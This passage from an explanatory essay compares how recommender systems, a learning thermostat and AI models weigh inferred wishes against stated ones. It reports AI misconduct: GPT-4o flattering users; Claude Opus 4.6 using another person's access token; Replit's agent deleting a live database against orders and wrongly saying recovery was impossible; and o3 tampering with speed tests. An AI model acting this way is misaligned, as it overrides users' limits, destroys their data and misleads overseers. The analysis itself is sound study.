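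A newer study suggests that engagement can be a misleading guide to what people value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts that users followed matched their own fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated slightly negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

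Likes and reposts matched people's values much better than replies did. For Democrats, the relationship between replies and values was even slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to posts in order to argue with them. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a woman has a 30% chance of liking a friend's post and a 2% chance of replying angrily to a stranger's. The friend's post scores 0.30 and the stranger's scores 27 × 0.02 = 0.54, so the stranger's appears first. If she replies, the algorithm becomes more likely to show her similar posts.

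She meant to send that reply, so the error lies in the system's use of replies as evidence of what people want to see. Epstein and colleagues caution that nobody has tested this explanation experimentally, and their records of participants' own actions contained only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

### A thermostat that learned from exceptions

The Nest thermostat, which went on sale in 2011, inferred a heating and cooling schedule from the temperatures residents set by hand. Rayoung Yang and Mark Newman interviewed 23 people about living with one for *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), and ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks.

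People liked the thermostat overall but found its intelligent features less useful than they had expected. It could not detect why someone had changed the temperature, and people had trouble working out what it had learned. Suppose a woman turns the heating up on a Tuesday evening because she has the flu. The thermostat raises the temperature at once, as an ordinary one would. If it also uses her action as evidence of what she wants on Tuesdays, it may heat the house the following week, when she is well and would rather save the money. She can turn it down again, but she first has to notice, and then she has to guess what the thermostat will learn from the correction.

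Some residents found ways to work around the thermostat's mistakes. Yang and Newman proposed letting people mark an adjustment as an exception, so that the system would obey it without learning from it. OpenAI's current rule that a request made in one situation is not a lasting preference has the same purpose. The study shows that residents thought the thermostat misread them, but because it relied on interviews and diaries, it does not show how often the learned schedule would have suited them better than one they had set themselves.

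### Approval as evidence: the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company said it had added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

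A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, but it indicates only that the user liked the reply. OpenAI treated it in training as evidence that the reply served her, which does not follow if she liked the reply because it agreed with her.

Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off. But its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a limited test seemed to like the model. OpenAI had no evaluation that measured flattery. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

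OpenAI's account doesn't describe any user who asked for honest criticism and got praise instead, so it documents misleading evidence but not a system overriding a stated wish. The flattery conflicted instead with OpenAI's own Model Spec, in which OpenAI had already told models not to flatter people. The testers' doubts and the public complaints, which came from outside the ratings, are the best evidence that the ratings were misleading, but they don't show how many users the update harmed.

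### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Agents that write code and operate computers can depart from an instruction in ways that are much harder to undo. An agent may do so because it has concluded that the person would want something else, because it has made a mistake, or because it is trying to raise a score. The outcome can look the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires records of the agent's reasoning.

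Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 gives a clear example of an inference about purpose. In a benchmark it describes, the model plays an airline's service agent, and a distressed customer asks to change a basic economy ticket. The airline's rules do not allow changes to such tickets, and the benchmark expects a refusal. The model noticed that the rules did allow the customer to upgrade to a higher cabin, where tickets could be changed, and proposed upgrading the ticket and then changing it.

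The customer would have got what she needed, and every step complied with the written rules. The benchmark still counted the answer as a failure. Whether the model was right depends on why the airline has the rule. If the airline wants people to pay more for flexibility, an upgrade achieves that. If it wants these bookings left alone, the model defeated the rule's purpose. Anthropic acknowledged that in other settings, a clever way around a constraint could count as gaming the rules. No real airline was involved, so none could say which reading it preferred.

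Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that when the model lacked the access it needed for a task on the code-sharing site GitHub, it found a misplaced access token and used it without asking, although it knew the token belonged to someone else. In another case, it used a setting despite a warning in the setting's name, in capital letters, not to use it for other purposes. The model was plainly trying to finish what the user had asked for, but the card does not report that it concluded the user would have approved of the method.

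The best-known case from 2025 looks like plain error. *Fortune* reported that July that the investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by the company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent's later explanation was that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. A language model's account of its past behavior is weak evidence of what caused it, and even this account did not mention any belief that Lemkin wanted the data deleted. He was able to restore the data, although the agent had reported that this was impossible. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced a stricter separation between test and live databases.

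In other cases, a model departs from the user's wishes to get a better score. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), the evaluation organization METR describes how OpenAI's o3, when asked to make programs run faster, sometimes tampered with the speed measurement. When METR later asked the model whether the user had intended this, it answered no ten times out of ten. Better inference about the user's goals would not have prevented the tampering, because the model could already identify those goals.

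Departing from the literal request clearly helped in some of the gem puzzles and in AssistanceZero's house-building, but in both cases the researchers had fixed the person's goal in advance and could check the result against it. Ordinary users of coding agents rarely write down their goals so completely. When an agent does more than they asked, their complaints, or lack of them, are often the only evidence of whether it helped.

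### The cases compared

| Case | What the person asked for | What the system inferred, and from what | What prevailed | Independent evidence of who was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping with a robot arm | Particular movements of the arm | The object she wanted, from the joystick | A mixture of both | People were faster with help, but nothing measured which path they wanted |
| Spearing food with a robot arm | A bite named aloud, which the arm did not use | The bite she wanted, from the joystick | Usually both agreed; the arm resisted small corrections | Yes: the arm helped people get the bite they had named, but they were right about where it lay |
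| YouTube | No more videos like this one | Continued interest, probably from viewing | Often the inference in Mozilla's audit; mostly the request with automated accounts | None |
| TikTok | No more videos on a topic | Renewed interest, from later viewing | The request at first, then sometimes the inference | None, because the accounts were automated |
| Twitter and X | Nothing directly; surveys recorded people's wishes and values | Interest in a post, from clicks, replies and time spent | The inference | Partial: survey answers contradicted it for political tweets |
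| Nest thermostat | A temperature for now | A lasting schedule, from manual changes | The request at first, then the inference | None beyond residents' own accounts |
| GPT-4o update | No documented request for or against flattery | That agreeable replies served people, from ratings | The inference, until OpenAI withdrew the update | Partial: testers' doubts and public complaints |
| Claude Opus 4.5 as airline agent | A changed ticket (customer); no changes to such tickets (airline) | That an upgrade would satisfy both, from the rules and the customer's situation | The inference | Disputed: the benchmark expected a refusal |
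| Claude Opus 4.6 with a found token | A finished task on GitHub | No documented inference that the user would approve | The agent's own method | None reported |
| Replit's agent | No changes without permission | No documented inference about his wishes | The agent's error | Yes: the user objected and restored the data |
| o3 in speed tests | A faster program | The user's real intention, which the model could state when asked | The score | Yes: the model's own answers and METR's review |
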